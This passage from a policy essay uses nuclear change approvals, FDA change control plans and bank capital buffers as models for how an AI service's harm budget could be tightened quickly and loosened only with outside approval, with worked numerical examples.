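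The NRC now wants to let operators approve more changes themselves. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) accepted a risk-based alternative to the 50.59 criteria for some newer reactors, and in July it proposed a wider change. Under NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, an operator could use a numerical risk estimate to show that a change does not cause a "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood of an accident or malfunction. According to ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's reactor safety committee, the added core-damage risk would have to be below 1 in 2 million a year and the total below 1 in 10,000. The invented plant could make almost 120 changes of that size before it reached the limit on total risk.

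Operators could also change some calculation methods without approval if the NRC had approved their programme for checking such methods. This would speed up honest improvements but weaken the protection against operators choosing a new model because its results are convenient. The ACRS letter says the NRC would approve the process, and that operators could use it only for models whose errors pose a low or medium risk.

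The committee broadly supports the proposal but found little guidance on how an operator should judge whether enough protection remains. NRC staff make that judgement today when they review applications. The committee recommends that the staff's early audits of self-approved changes focus on that judgement. Comments closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

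### Medical software: agreeing the changes in advance

Nuclear operators apply for one change at a time, which would be slow for software retrained every few months. The FDA lets makers of medical AI apply once for a series of future changes by submitting a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued guidance on writing them for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

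A plan has three parts. The maker describes the specific modifications it expects to make. It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each new version, including the results a version must achieve. It then assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and together. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product. The maker then needs no new application to release a modification that follows the plan, but it must apply again to go beyond the plan or, in most cases, to change it.

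Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Under its plan, the company may retrain the software on scans from more hospitals. Each new version must find at least 184 of 200 strokes in a test set and correctly clear at least 704 of 800 healthy scans.

| What the company wants to do | Result | May it go ahead without asking? |
|---|---|---|
| Release version A | Finds 188 strokes and clears 712 healthy scans | Yes |
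| Release version B | Finds 190 strokes but clears only 680 healthy scans | No, because it fails one of the tests |
| Offer the software for children | Outside the plan | No |
| Lower the pass mark to 180 strokes | Changes the plan | No |

The company can therefore improve its software quickly, but it cannot lower the standard. The plan also limits reallocation, because the company cannot make up for extra false alarms by finding more strokes.

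The FDA has to check that the test is hard to game. A version that truly finds 90% of strokes, below the required 92%, still has about a 21% chance of passing by finding at least 184 of 200. If the company trained four such versions and their results were independent, there would be about a 61% chance that at least one would pass. A good plan therefore limits repeated attempts or requires fresh scans for each attempt.

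By mid-2025, the FDA's public list included more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but only a small share had one of these plans. The plans also suit narrow products best. A maker of stroke software can list most of the changes it will want, but the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know what a new version will be able to do until after training. Such a developer could still use a plan for routine changes to filters and access rules, and apply separately for each major new model.

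### Bank capital: slow to tighten, quick to loosen

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators from the main economies agreed on an extra layer, the countercyclical capital buffer, as part of the Basel III rules. A national authority raises the buffer, normally to no more than 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, when lending grows dangerously fast. It announces an increase up to 12 months before banks have to comply, but a cut can take effect immediately.

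The Basel guidance suggests a buffer based on how far a country's ratio of credit to national income is above its long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero up to two percentage points above trend and rises steadily to 2.5% at ten points, so at six points it is 1.25%. This figure is a starting point, and the authority may depart from it.

Suppose a bank has £10 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, which just meets a 10% requirement. The authority then raises the buffer by one percentage point. If the bank has a year to comply, it can keep £1 billion of its profits and go on lending as before. If it had to comply overnight and could not raise new capital, it would have to cut its risk-weighted assets to about £91 billion. If every bank did this at once, businesses would lose credit, some would fail, and the banks would take further losses.

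A sudden cut has the opposite effect. On 11 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Bank of England cut the British buffer from 1% to zero with immediate effect, and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. Restoring the buffer took much longer. The Bank announced in December 2021 that it would return to 1% a year later, and in July 2022 that it would rise to 2% in July 2023.

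This reverses the usual safety preference because sudden tightening can itself cause the disaster that the limit is meant to prevent. Banks also build up the buffer in good years to use in bad ones. An AI service's filter is different, since attacks do not become less harmful when the operator switches it off. For most AI systems, quick tightening and slow loosening remain safer. But if hospitals came to depend on the AI service for urgent medical advice, shutting it down without warning could kill people. The operator would then need a safe substitute, such as an older version of the model, before it could use its power to tighten.

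The authority also decides when to release the buffer for all banks at once, so quick loosening does not depend on claims by the company that wants it.

### A worked allocation

The table illustrates how these ideas could fit together for the AI service, starting from 100 million uses and a budget of one serious harm a year. The periods and percentages are examples that no regulator or developer has adopted.

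| Decision | Who makes it | How quickly | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten: restrict use, strengthen a filter or shut down | The operator's safety officer on duty, or the outside authority | Within hours | The operator tells the authority within three days and keeps a substitute ready for urgent medical users |
| Lift an emergency restriction | The operator's chief risk officer | The same day | Expected harm is back within the approved budget, and the officer records why |
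| Raise the risk estimate | The operator | At once | The operator acts on the higher figure while it checks it |
| Lower the risk estimate by changing the method | The authority, with advice from independent reviewers | After three months | The operator runs the old and new methods side by side |
| Reallocate between uses | The chief risk officer | After 14 days' notice to the authority | No group's share rises by more than a tenth in a year; larger moves need approval |
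| Loosen the budget | The authority | Within 90 days, after public comment | Independent estimates of risks and benefits, and published reasons |

Approval of a looser budget lapses after 12 months. It lapses sooner if the operator exceeds the level of use it applied for, or releases a new model that is not covered by a list of changes agreed in advance. The budget then returns to one harm a year unless the authority has renewed the approval.

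Suppose somebody posts a jailbreak that doubles attackers' success rate, and the expected number of harms rises from one a year to two. The safety officer halves the service's use that afternoon, which brings the number back to one. Ten days later the engineers finish a better filter, and the chief risk officer lifts the restriction. Neither officer needs outside permission, because the budget has not changed. If the operator had to apply to the authority before lifting every precaution, safety officers would hesitate to take any.

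In June demand reaches 200 million uses. At a risk of 1 in 100 million per use, the operator would need a budget of two harms. It argues that the extra uses would save two lives a year. The authority checks this with independent researchers and approves 1.5 harms for 12 months, so the operator has to cut the risk per use by a quarter to serve everyone. If the approval then lapses and the operator has not cut the risk further, it can serve only 133 million uses. The operator therefore has to make its case again each year to keep the higher budget, which otherwise expires without the public having to act.

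If the operator had split its original budget equally between ordinary chat and medical advice, the chief risk officer could raise the medical share from 0.5 harms to 0.55 by giving notice, but would need approval to raise it to 0.8.

The authority has to follow the same procedure to loosen the budget on its own initiative. Otherwise a new government could tell it to loosen the budget overnight, which the operator could not do.

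No AI law or developer's framework yet fully divides the decision this way. The European Commission can order stronger safeguards, but developers do not need its consent to weaken their frameworks. Some of Anthropic's risk reports need approval from its board and trustees, who are not a public authority. The federal floor that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would let states tighten Congress's safety requirements but not loosen them. The proposal does not specify who would have to approve a lower floor.

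### Starting with a loose limit

A developer that expects trouble loosening its limit later has a reason to ask for a loose one at the start. If the AI service's operator thinks it may need a budget of two harms next year, it will request two now and spend less on safeguards in the meantime. California's law already gives developers a similar reason to promise little.

An outside authority can reduce this problem by setting the first budget itself and making that approval expire like any other. Cutting the budget whenever an operator does better than required would punish careful operators, who would learn to use up their allowance. Nuclear regulators offer a better incentive by letting an operator that asks to increase one risk cite earlier changes that reduced the plant's total risk.

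Developers also need some chance that the authority will approve a looser budget. If it refused every request, the one-way rule would become a fixed limit, and developers would put their effort into getting around it.

### Calling a reset a re-estimate

The easiest way for an operator to get around the approval rule is to leave the budget alone and produce a lower estimate of expected harm. The worked allocation therefore requires approval for any new method that gives a lower figure. Suppose the operator's new method puts expected harm at 0.5 a year and the old one puts it at one. The operator has to stay within budget on both estimates during the three-month comparison. If the reviewers conclude that the new method is better, the authority can accept it and then decide separately whether to tighten the budget, so that the public keeps the benefit, or let the operator double its use.

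An operator can still get around this by keeping its method and changing the inputs, for instance by assuming that fewer people will attempt an attack. The authority therefore also needs access to the inputs and the power to insist on its own figures. Audits like those Illinois will require could help detect such changes but could not reverse them.

A three-month delay also deprives users of a useful service if the old method was badly wrong. The authority could reduce this loss by approving a small increase in use during the comparison and withdrawing it if the new method fails.

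### An approver without the staff to judge

This arrangement depends on an authority that can tell a good application from a bad one. Even the NRC, which has regulated reactors for half a century, may struggle. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, acknowledged that its new risk-based programmes will need the right staff skills and management discipline to work. He worried about programmes that exist on paper but are too difficult to use. An AI regulator would begin with fewer experts and no settled method for estimating risk.

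A new authority could save staff time by letting the operator approve small changes and auditing a sample of them. Suppose an operator approves 50 changes in a year, including five it should have sent to the authority. If the authority audits ten at random, it has about a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. That is a useful deterrent if the penalty is severe, such as losing the right to approve its own changes. The authority should still review every change to a system's most dangerous capabilities, because sampling is poor protection when a single bad change could cause a catastrophe.

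Applicants could pay for the reviews through fees, as nuclear operators and medical device makers do in the United States, but they should not choose their reviewers. Applicants should also have to prove their case, as they do in those industries.

The law also has to settle what happens when the authority misses its deadline. If silence counts as approval, a government can loosen every limit by cutting the authority's staff. If silence counts as refusal, the same cuts will hold back safe and useful services. Refusal is still the better default for severe and irreversible harms, because operators have the money and the motive to make sure legislators hear about the delay.
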